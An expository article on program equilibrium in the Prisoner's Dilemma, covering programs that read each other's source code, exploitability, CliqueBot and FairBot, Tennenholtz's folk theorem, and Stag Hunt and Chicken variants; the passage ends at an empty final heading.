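# Exploitable programs and cooperative equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

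## The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners that usually goes with it (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

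Since the 1980s, a small literature has studied a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player writes a computer program that reads the other program's source code before it moves. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in this variant, although self-interested players cannot sustain it in the ordinary game played once. This requires that no opponent can defect against either program and still get its cooperation.

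The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects (D)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. The temptation payoff, T = 3, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation pays each player the reward, R = 2, and mutual defection pays each the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets the sucker payoff, S = 0. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) uses these four.

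If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is one unit better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and Row can work this out from her own payoffs without any theory of how Column thinks. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

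Howard gives two further arguments for defecting. The first is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The second is that defection is the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may bring 0. This second argument depends entirely on the sucker payoff, S = 0, whereas the argument from dominance depends on it only in the case where Column defects. If Row were certain that Column would cooperate, she would still defect, because 3 is more than 2.

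All of this assumes that Column's move stays the same when Row changes hers. Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument against that assumption in 1966: two fully rational players in identical positions reason identically, so each can expect the other to do whatever she does and should therefore cooperate. Critics reply that Row's choice does not cause Column's, however alike they are, and philosophers still disagree about who is right. Howard sidestepped the dispute by replacing the people with programs, since whether one program's move depends on the text of another is a matter of fact.

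### The program game

The idea of letting players inspect each other came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, in this case the player's program. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's article only just before his own went to print in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the name "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* and extended the analysis to games in general. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the concept to Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all used the same example, a program that cooperates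 only with exact copies of itself.

The program game runs in four steps:

1. Each player submits a program, without having seen the other player's.
2. A computer gives each program the source code of the other as input.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs C or D.
4. The two outputs pick out a cell of the payoff matrix, and the players receive the payoffs in that cell.

X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes after reading program Y. If one player submits X and the other submits Y, the outcome is the pair (X(Y), Y(X)). Each player's only decision is which program to submit.

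Each program in this game can read its opponent's code but can't see its opponent's move, because the two moves are simultaneous, as in the ordinary game. It can learn about the coming move only from the code, for instance by comparing the code with some other text, running it, or proving something about it. Tennenholtz traces this possibility to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their own disk space to public use, and each would most like to keep his own closed while the other opens his.

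Many of the programs in this literature also need their own source code, for example to work out what the opponent will do on reading it. Some models provide it. In the others, a programmer can use quining, a standard technique for writing a program that reconstructs its own text, so providing the code is only a convenience.

The rules must also specify which programs players may submit (the program space), because those programs are the strategies of the new game. Tennenholtz defines a small language with assignments, comparisons and if-then-else statements, and he deters players from submitting faulty programs by giving those who do a payoff worse than any in the original game. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider the special-purpose language a shortcoming and prove their results for programs in any language.

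### Programs that never halt and programs that randomise

A program can run its opponent's code to see what it does, then respond. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever moves. Other pairs have no consistent outcome. If one program is meant to match its opponent's move and the other is meant to play the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. The payoff matrix has no entry for a program that makes no move, so the rules have to specify what happens.

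Tennenholtz bans loops, which guarantees that every program stops. Howard considers two other rules, one that sets a fixed time limit and one that requires only that a program always stop eventually. The time limit is easy to enforce. The second rule allows more programs, but no algorithm can check in every case whether a program meets it.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs and instead reduces payoffs according to running time. A player whose program never halts gets zero, and an opponent whose program does halt gets the best payoff its move could have earned. With the matrix above, that is 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Fortnow then multiplies each player's payoff by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that player's program took. A player therefore never gains by stalling.

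*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt against each other. When checking whether a player could do better with another program, it considers only alternatives that do halt.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead use formulas of Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to represent programs in their proofs. Agent X cooperates with agent Y if the formula X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. Each such formula is true or false even if no computation ever determines which, so every agent has a definite move against every other. These agents are less realistic than actual programs because they may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues hold that versions with a limit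 on proof length behave the same way, given suitable limits. Critch and colleagues are less sure that existing results in logic establish this for all of the agents.

Randomness can enter through a program's output or through the choice of program. In Tennenholtz's model, each player picks a single program, which may output probabilities, such as cooperation with probability 0.9, so payoffs are expected payoffs. A program that cooperates with probability p against an opponent that always defects earns p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p, so a small chance of cooperating lowers its player's expected payoff slightly. In Fortnow's model, programs are deterministic, but players may choose at random which program to submit.

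Cooper and colleagues also keep the programs deterministic but give them sequences of random numbers, and they distinguish private sequences, which only one program reads, from a shared sequence, which all the programs read. A shared sequence lets two programs correlate their moves, as two people can by watching the same coin toss, and this changes which outcomes simulating programs can sustain.

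For the definitions that follow, take every program in the program space to be deterministic and to halt against every other.

### Program equilibrium

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Let u(X, Y) be the payoff to a player who submits X against an opponent who submits Y. The pair (X, Y) is a program equilibrium if

- u(X, Y) ≥ u(X′, Y) for every program X′ in the program space, and
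- u(Y, X) ≥ u(Y′, X) for every program Y′ in the program space.

Only a strict gain upsets an equilibrium. If some other program would do exactly as well, the pair still qualifies.

Equilibrium is defined as in the ordinary game, but a player who changes strategy can now also change the opponent's move. If Row switches from program X to X′, Column's program Y stays the same, but it now reads X′ instead of X, so Y(X′) may differ from Y(X). If a player replaces a cooperating program with a defecting one, the opponent's program may defect too, which reduces her payoff from 2 to 1. The dominance argument therefore still applies to the moves C and D, but not to the choice of a program. However, if Y cooperates with even one program that defects against it, Y cannot be part of a cooperative equilibrium, because Row would gain by switching to that program.

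### CooperateBot and DefectBot

The two simplest programs ignore their input:

```
CooperateBot(opponent_source): return C
DefectBot(opponent_source):    return D
```

The outcomes of their pairings follow from the code. Two CooperateBots both output C and earn 2 each. When CooperateBot meets DefectBot, the moves are (C, D), so CooperateBot's player gets the sucker payoff of 0 and DefectBot's player gets 3. Swapping the seats swaps the payoffs. Two DefectBots earn 1 each.

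| | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This matrix is the same as the original. If players could submit only these two programs, access to source code would change nothing, and submitting DefectBot would be the dominant strategy. Any new equilibrium requires programs whose moves depend on the opponent's source code.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in any program space that contains DefectBot, the program that always defects. A player who faces DefectBot earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so no program can earn more than 1 against it, and two DefectBots are a program equilibrium. Every other equilibrium must also give each player at least 1, because a player who expected less could submit DefectBot, which always earns at least 1.

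Tennenholtz proved that when programs may randomise, any pair of expected payoffs that two independent players could produce in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the result of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least 1. Reading source code therefore makes mutual cooperation, at (2, 2), a possible equilibrium outcome, but mutual defection, at (1, 1), remains one too.

### Exploitable and unexploitable programs

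Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. CooperateBot is exploitable because it outputs C against DefectBot, which outputs D. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never outputs C.

In zero-sum games such as poker, by contrast, the "exploitability" of a strategy is the amount an opponent gains by playing a best response to it.

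The definition depends only on moves, so the same programs would be exploitable if the sucker payoff fell from 0 to −100. With the payoffs used here, being exploited pays a player 0 and the other three outcomes pay 1, 2 or 3. A program is therefore unexploitable exactly when it guarantees its player at least 1, the punishment payoff, which is also DefectBot's worst-case payoff.

A program is exploitable if even one opponent can exploit it, however contrived or unlikely to be submitted that opponent is. Whether a program is exploitable therefore depends on which programs the rules allow. If the rules excluded every program that ever defects, even CooperateBot would be unexploitable. Allowing more programs can make an unexploitable program exploitable, but not the reverse.

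The definition of an unexploitable program also does not restrict how the program treats opponents that cooperate with it. DefectBot, for example, is unexploitable and gets a payoff of 3 by defecting against CooperateBot. CooperateBot never takes advantage of an opponent, but it is exploitable. A player who wants mutual cooperation in equilibrium needs a program that is unexploitable, like DefectBot, but still cooperates with the other player's program.

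## A program that always cooperates

Two CooperateBots earn 2 each, but they are not a program equilibrium. Either player could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot, since the other player's CooperateBot would still output C.

CooperateBot does not use the source code it receives, so a player who faces it is back in the ordinary game, where her choice affects only her own move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, generalize this to constant programs, which make the same move against every opponent. They prove that if the rules allow every constant program, a pair of constant programs is a program equilibrium exactly when their two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. No program can change the move of a constant opponent, so a player facing one can do no better than submit the constant program that plays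 her best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only pair of constant programs in equilibrium is two DefectBots.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about each other, such as a record of how the other program behaves on a set of test inputs. Suppose each player can always swap her program for one that makes a different move but gives her opponent's program the same information. The swap then can't affect the opponent's move. If the players don't randomise, the only outcomes they can reach in equilibrium are the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

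### When a cooperating pair is an equilibrium

CooperateBot fails because DefectBot exploits it. The same reasoning covers every pair of programs that cooperate with each other:

*A pair of programs that cooperate with each other is a program equilibrium if and only if no program in the program space exploits either of them.*

This result is derived from the definitions rather than taken from the literature, although one half of the argument is familiar. It assumes that both players choose from the same program space and that all programs are deterministic and halt.

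Let X be Row's program and Y be Column's. They cooperate with each other, so each player earns R = 2.

- **If no program exploits X or Y, the pair is an equilibrium.** Suppose Row switches from X to some other program X′. The only payoff above 2 is T = 3, and Row gets it only if X′(Y) = D and Y(X′) = C. But then X′ exploits Y, and no program does. Row therefore earns at most 2 whatever she switches to. The same argument, with X in place of Y, applies to Column.
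- **If some program exploits X or Y, the pair is not an equilibrium.** Suppose a program Z exploits Y. Row can then submit Z instead of X and earn 3 instead of 2. If Z exploits X, Column can gain by submitting Z instead of Y.

Duclaux and colleagues use the first half to show that two copies of DUPOC(k), which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, are an equilibrium for large k. Each player earns R, and neither can earn more by switching programs because no program exploits DUPOC(k).

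Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, applies similar reasoning to different programs playing each other. He shows that any two of four programs from earlier papers cooperate, given suitable settings. Three of the programs search for proofs, and the fourth usually runs its opponent's code and copies the result. No opponent can do better against any of the four than mutual cooperation, so any two of them also form an equilibrium. The players therefore don't need to agree in advance on which of the four to submit.

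In a cooperative equilibrium, the two programs must cooperate with each other and each must be unexploitable. For example, FairBot and DefectBot are both unexploitable, but they defect against each other, so their players earn 1 each. This pair is not an equilibrium, because DefectBot's player could earn 2 by submitting FairBot instead.

The result needs rewording for programs that randomise. A program that cooperates with DefectBot one time in a hundred is exploitable under the definition, but its opponents may still be unable to earn more than 2 on average.

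### Finding the program that exploits

A program that defects against DefectBot can still be exploited. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome of every match among eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k) and TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot but cooperates with a program called OBot, even though OBot defects against it. Two TitForTatBots cooperate with each other, but either player could earn more by submitting OBot instead.

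The eight programs form 36 pairings, counting each program's match against itself. For large k, 12 of the 36 end in mutual cooperation, and CooperateBot takes part in five of those 12. In 11 of the 12, at least one of the two programs can be exploited by some program among the eight. The exception, DUPOC(k) against itself, is also the only equilibrium among the 12. The count of 12 assumes one answer to an open question about the length of proofs. With the other answer, two more pairings would also end in mutual cooperation, but DUPOC(k) against itself would still be the only equilibrium among the 14.

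The program space matters too, as JustBot illustrates. Barasz and colleagues designed this program to cooperate with an opponent exactly when it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot therefore makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, but it is less safe. Suppose an opponent cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else. JustBot can prove that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects because JustBot's text is different. When FairBot plays the same opponent, both cooperate.

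Barasz and colleagues use the term "modal agent" for a program whose move depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, and not on how the opponent's code is written. No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way. A modal agent makes the same move against JustBot and FairBot, so one that exploited JustBot would also exploit FairBot, which is impossible. Two JustBots cooperate with each other. They are an equilibrium if players may submit only modal agents, but not if players may also submit programs that compare source code.

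### FairBot against CooperateBot

FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound. It is not guaranteed to halt, but it still has a definite move against every opponent, which is all the argument above requires. CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove from its code, so FairBot cooperates with it and both earn 2.

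CooperateBot's player has no reason to switch, because he could earn more than 2 only with a program that exploits FairBot, and no such program exists. But FairBot's player can earn 3 by switching to DefectBot, because CooperateBot will still cooperate. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium, even though FairBot can't be exploited, because being unexploitable removes only the opponent's reason to switch.

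FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, as Barasz and colleagues show, so the three programs produce these payoffs:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rules allowed only CooperateBot and FairBot, every match would end in mutual cooperation and every pair of programs would be an equilibrium. If the rules also allowed DefectBot, the only cooperative equilibrium would be for both players to submit FairBot. Both players submitting DefectBot would also be an equilibrium.

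The payoffs in the table also show where a series of profitable switches can lead. Suppose FairBot is playing against CooperateBot, and the players can change programs one at a time. FairBot's player switches to DefectBot and gets 3, which leaves CooperateBot's player with 0. CooperateBot's player can raise this to 1 by switching to either DefectBot or FairBot. If he chooses DefectBot, the players are at an equilibrium with 1 each. If he chooses FairBot, the other player can gain by switching back to FairBot, which leads to an equilibrium with 2 each. In the actual program game, both players submit once and at the same time, so this series only illustrates their incentives.

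Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot "wastes utility" when it cooperates with CooperateBot. With these payoffs it wastes 1, the difference between T and R.

### The gain from exploiting and the loss from being exploited

A pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium because T is greater than R. If Row switches to DefectBot, her payoff rises from R to T, a gain of T − R = 1. Column's payoff falls from 2 to the sucker payoff, S = 0, which is the risk a player takes by submitting CooperateBot. The size of S doesn't affect Row's incentive to switch, however, because that depends only on her own payoffs. She would gain as much if Column's payoff fell to 1.9 or to −8.

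One-sided exploitation is not an equilibrium either. If Row submits DefectBot and Column submits CooperateBot, Column earns the sucker payoff, S = 0. He could earn P = 1, a gain of P − S = 1, by submitting DefectBot or any other program that defects against DefectBot.

If the program space contains DefectBot, no exploitable program can be part of an equilibrium, cooperative or not, in which each player picks a single program. Suppose Column's program in such an equilibrium were exploitable. Row could earn T by submitting a program that exploits it, so she must already be earning T, which leaves Column with S. But Column could earn at least P by submitting DefectBot, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Players who choose their programs at random can still give CooperateBot some probability in equilibrium, if they also give enough probability to programs that defect against DefectBot.

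An unexploitable program avoids this loss, since it always gets at least P. The philosopher David Gauthier recommended constrained maximisation, a rule with a similar guarantee: cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did, and defect otherwise. Peter Danielson later wrote a program that approximates the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program seems sure to get at least P whenever it and its opponent both produce a move.

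The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to dilemmas in which both differences are positive. In these, a "foul dealer" can raise his own payoff above what he would get from universal cooperation and lower someone else's below what they would get from universal defection. Pettit's example is disarmament in a world without government. If everyone else disarms, a lone holdout can subjugate them and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. An ordinary free rider only enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma allows foul dealing, because T is above R and S is below P.

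Setting either difference to zero shows the effect of the other. If T falls to 2, so that T = R, a player facing CooperateBot gains nothing by switching from CooperateBot to DefectBot. Two CooperateBots are then an equilibrium, even though DefectBot exploits them. If T stays at 3 and P falls to 0 instead, so that P = S, a player facing DefectBot earns 0 whatever he submits, so DefectBot against CooperateBot becomes an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games with one such tie weak Prisoner's Dilemmas. It states that mutual defection is still their only equilibrium, even counting outcomes that a player could leave without loss. Both examples contradict this, because each has another equilibrium of that kind.

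### The same programs in other games

A larger change in the payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt if it makes R higher than T, or into Chicken if it makes S higher than P. The code of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot does not use the payoffs, so these programs make the same moves in all three games, and only the players' incentives change.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
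|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 1 |
| T − R | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| P − S | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two CooperateBots | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| DefectBot against CooperateBot | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Two DefectBots | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

### The Stag Hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to hunt hare alone with a good chance of success. Cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare.

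CooperateBot is as exploitable here as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its player earns 0 against DefectBot. But DefectBot's player earns only 2 and would have earned 3 by submitting CooperateBot, so two CooperateBots are an equilibrium. Every pair of programs that cooperate with each other is an equilibrium of this game, whatever they do against other opponents, because no outcome gives a player more than 3. The first half of the earlier proof still holds, but the second half fails because a player no longer gains by exploiting a cooperating program.

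The sucker payoff determines how risky it is to submit CooperateBot. Suppose Row believes that Column has submitted CooperateBot with probability q and DefectBot otherwise. Her expected payoffs are

- qR + (1 − q)S if she submits CooperateBot, and
- qT + (1 − q)P if she submits DefectBot.

The first exceeds the second by q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S), so CooperateBot is the better choice if

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

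With the payoffs in the table, this threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If S falls to −8, the threshold rises to 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, and Row should submit CooperateBot only if she is more than 90% sure that Column has too. Two CooperateBots are an equilibrium in both cases. A lower S makes this equilibrium harder to reach for players who are unsure of each other, but neither has a reason to switch once both have submitted CooperateBot.

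The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0, where the threshold is 3/4. A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both possibilities as equally likely, and she would then hunt hare. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium when T + P > R + S, or equivalently when the threshold is above 1/2. With the payoffs in the table, T + P = R + S, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

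A more cautious player might choose the option with the better worst case, which is hare in every Stag Hunt because S is the lowest payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this rule suits zero-sum games, where a rational opponent wants to keep one's payoff low. In a Stag Hunt, an opponent who defects against a cooperator also lowers his own payoff. Column therefore has no reason to exploit Row, and she can doubt him only because of what he believes or the mistakes he might make.

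The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, because cooperating is worse for every value of q. Submitting CooperateBot instead of DefectBot lowers Row's expected payoff by q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), where T − R is what she loses if the other program cooperates and P − S is what she loses if it defects. With the standard payoffs both differences are 1, so her expected loss is 1 whatever she believes.

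Reading source code can remove the risk in the Stag Hunt. If Row submits FairBot, she earns 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, the best possible result against each. If Column has submitted one of these two programs, Row no longer needs to estimate q. An unexploitable program therefore still protects her against a bad outcome in the Stag Hunt, although the cooperative equilibrium does not depend on it.

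### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve (cooperate) or keep going (defect). If both keep going, they crash and each gets the worst payoff, P = 0. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going gets S = 1.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium in Chicken, because a player who switches to DefectBot gains T − R = 1. It is also still true that a cooperating pair is an equilibrium if and only if no program exploits either member. The same proof works because it uses only the fact that T is the only payoff higher than R.

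In Chicken, the exploited player has no reason to switch programs. Against DefectBot, CooperateBot's player earns 1, and any program that defects would earn him 0. DefectBot's player is already earning 3, so he has no reason to switch either. Exploitation is therefore an equilibrium, and either player can be the one who benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploitable program cannot be part of an equilibrium.

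In Chicken, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who submits an unexploitable program can still get the worst payoff. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so its player earns 0. CooperateBot is exploitable, but it is the cautious choice because its player earns at least 1 against any opponent. Two FairBots are still an equilibrium, with 2 for each player, but a player who submits FairBot gives up CooperateBot's guarantee of 1. Every equilibrium must give each player at least 1, since a player earning less could switch to CooperateBot. This minimum is exactly what CooperateBot's player earns when DefectBot exploits it.

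## A program that cooperates only with copies of itself

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all solved the problem of exploitation with the same program. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and defects otherwise:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source: return C
    else: return D
```

Barasz and colleagues named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls it IsMeBot. Its matches turn out as follows:

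| Opponent | CliqueBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | C | C | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | D | D | 1, 1 |

FairBot defects because CliqueBot really does defect against it, so a sound proof system contains no proof that CliqueBot cooperates.

Howard imagined a tournament in which every player meets every other player once. With five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, each DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 2 against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. If one DefectBot joins 99 CliqueBots, it earns 99 and each CliqueBot earns 197.

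### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot has to compare its own text with its opponent's. In Tennenholtz's language, the expression MY PROGRAM refers to the program's own text, so the comparison takes one line. If the rules supply only the opponent's code, CliqueBot has to produce its own text another way. It can't store a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because the program would then have to be longer than itself.

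Quining avoids this problem by storing only part of the text and rebuilding the rest from that part. Howard's version, first written in plain English, consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The algorithm checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then continues with the same passage in quotation marks. Only the algorithm's own text passes both checks.

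Howard also wrote the program in BASIC. It has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a closing line. The program compares its stored lines first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's stored data, and stops at the first difference.

In Python, a complete CliqueBot fits on two lines, if the variable `opponent` already holds the other program's source code:

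```
s = 's = %r\nprint("C" if opponent == s %% s else "D")'
print("C" if opponent == s % s else "D")
```

The first line stores a template. In it, `%r` marks where Python inserts a quoted copy of the template, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The expression `s % s` fills in the template, producing the full text of both lines, which the program compares with its opponent's source code.

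Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible in any ordinary programming language. For any computable rule f(e, x) that gives an output for each program e and input x, there is some program e that outputs f(e, x) on every input x, as if it had been given its own text. If the rule is "C if e = x, and D otherwise", that program is a CliqueBot. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, uses the theorem to prove that such programs exist, and notes that each rule has infinitely many programs that satisfy the theorem. There are therefore infinitely many CliqueBots with different texts, and any two of them defect against each other.

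### Why no opponent can exploit CliqueBot

CliqueBot cooperates with a program Y only if Y has the same text as CliqueBot. The two programs then carry out the same instructions on the same input, since each reads the other's text and the texts are identical. Y therefore also plays C. No program can defect while CliqueBot cooperates, so CliqueBot is unexploitable.

This argument holds whichever other programs the rules allow, because any opponent's text either matches CliqueBot's or doesn't. CliqueBot is therefore safe in every program space, whereas JustBot is safe among modal agents but can be exploited by programs that compare source code.

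The argument requires that the two copies have no other input that could make them behave differently. Tennenholtz's language lets a program look up whether it belongs to player 1 or player 2. For example, a program could defect against any text other than its own and, when the texts match, cooperate if it belongs to player 1 and defect if it belongs to player 2. Two copies of this program play (C, D), so the program is exploitable by its own copy. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it never looks up its player's number.

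The check compares two strings. It takes at most about as many steps as the program has characters, and it can stop at the first mismatch. CliqueBot never runs its opponent's code, so it always halts, even against an opponent that runs forever. It also doesn't try to prove anything about its opponent, so unlike FairBot's, its safety doesn't depend on the soundness of a proof system.

Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, since they cooperate and no program exploits either of them. They also satisfy a stronger condition, which is that a player who switches to any other text earns less. If Row switches, Column's CliqueBot defects, and Row earns at most 1 instead of 2. In the equilibrium between two FairBots, by contrast, a player can switch to CooperateBot and still earn 2.

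### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended CliqueBot to games in general by changing what the program does after comparing its opponent's text with its own. If the texts match, the program plays its part of some agreed outcome. Otherwise, it punishes the opponent as severely as the game allows.

This punishment can at most hold the opponent to the opponent's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible to their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, the most a player can get against an opponent who always defects.

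For two players, the program is

```
if opponent_source == my_source: play my part of the agreed outcome
else: play the strategy that holds the opponent to its minimax value
```

Both players submit the same text, and the program looks up its player's number to find out which part to play. With more than two players, the program also stores a table with one punishment strategy for each pair of punisher and deviator. Each copy checks the other players' texts in turn, and when it finds the first one that differs from its own, it plays its strategy for punishing that player.

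A player who submits a different program gets at most her minimax value. If the agreed outcome gives her at least that much, she has no reason to switch. A player in a two-player game can also secure her minimax value by submitting a program that ignores its input and plays a suitable mixture of moves, so no equilibrium gives her less. Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least her minimax value. He calls payoffs feasible if the players can produce them by randomising independently.

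Results of this type are called folk theorems, after similar ones for repeated games. In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds, whereas here a program punishes it in the only round, because the deviation is visible in the other program's source code.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers unequal outcomes as well as mutual cooperation. Suppose the agreed outcome is that Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 3/4. The expected payoffs are

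- Row: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 = 1.5
- Column: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25

If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Row would prefer (2, 2), but she can't get it by changing her own program.

Independent randomising does rule out some payoffs in other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. They get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different events. They could average 1.5 each by choosing the event with one coin toss that both can see, but not with separate tosses, because they would sometimes end up apart. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore doesn't cover (1.5, 1.5) in that game.

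### The no-gain condition in other games

In the unequal equilibrium above, Row cooperates every time and Column defects a quarter of the time. Row's program therefore sometimes gets the sucker payoff, yet neither player would gain by switching. To cover cases like this, and games whose moves aren't called cooperation and defection, the condition has to be about payoffs. If Row earns r in the equilibrium (X, Y), Column's program Y must satisfy

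u(X′, Y) ≤ r for every program X′ that Row could submit,

and Row's program must do the same for Column's payoff. In words, no deviator earns more than its equilibrium payoff. When the equilibrium outcome is mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, r is 2 and the condition is the same as being unexploitable, because only an exploiter earns more than 2.

The general condition limits what a deviator can gain, but it doesn't protect the player who submits the program. Defecting happens to do both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it can leave the player who defects with the worst payoff.

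A modified Prisoner's Dilemma separates the two more clearly. Suppose each player has a third move, "wreck", which gives that player −1 and gives the opponent 0 if the opponent cooperates or defects. If both wreck, both get −1. Each player's minimax value is now 0 instead of 1, so the players can agree that Row cooperates and Column defects, with payoffs (0, 3). If Row submits any other program, Column's program wrecks and Row still gets no more than 0. This threat makes one-sided exploitation an equilibrium, even though carrying it out would reduce Column's payoff from 3 to −1.

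### One added comment

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference is irrelevant. Critch gives the example of a copy with an added comment. The two programs follow the same instructions but defect against each other, so (C, C) becomes (D, D). The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. A few extra spaces are enough to cause defection in Howard's BASIC version, and a blank line at the end is enough in the Python version above. Cooper and colleagues call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle" for this reason.

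CliqueBot also fails to cooperate with programs designed to cooperate widely. Oesterheld points out that it is incompatible with all four programs that he showed to cooperate with one another.

A mismatch lowers each player's payoff by R − P = 1, but neither player receives the sucker payoff. Suppose Row assigns probability q to Column having submitted exactly her text, and 1 − q to Column having submitted some other version of CliqueBot. Her expected payoff from submitting CliqueBot is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, while DefectBot would give her 1. CliqueBot is therefore the better choice whenever q > 0, with no threshold like the one for CooperateBot in the Stag Hunt.

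The loss can still be large across a population. In Howard's tournament, 100 players who all submit the same version of CliqueBot earn 198 each. If they submit ten versions, with ten players to each, every player earns 9 × 2 + 90 × 1 = 108. If all 100 texts differ, each player earns 99, the same as in a population of 100 DefectBots.

### Recognising more than exact copies

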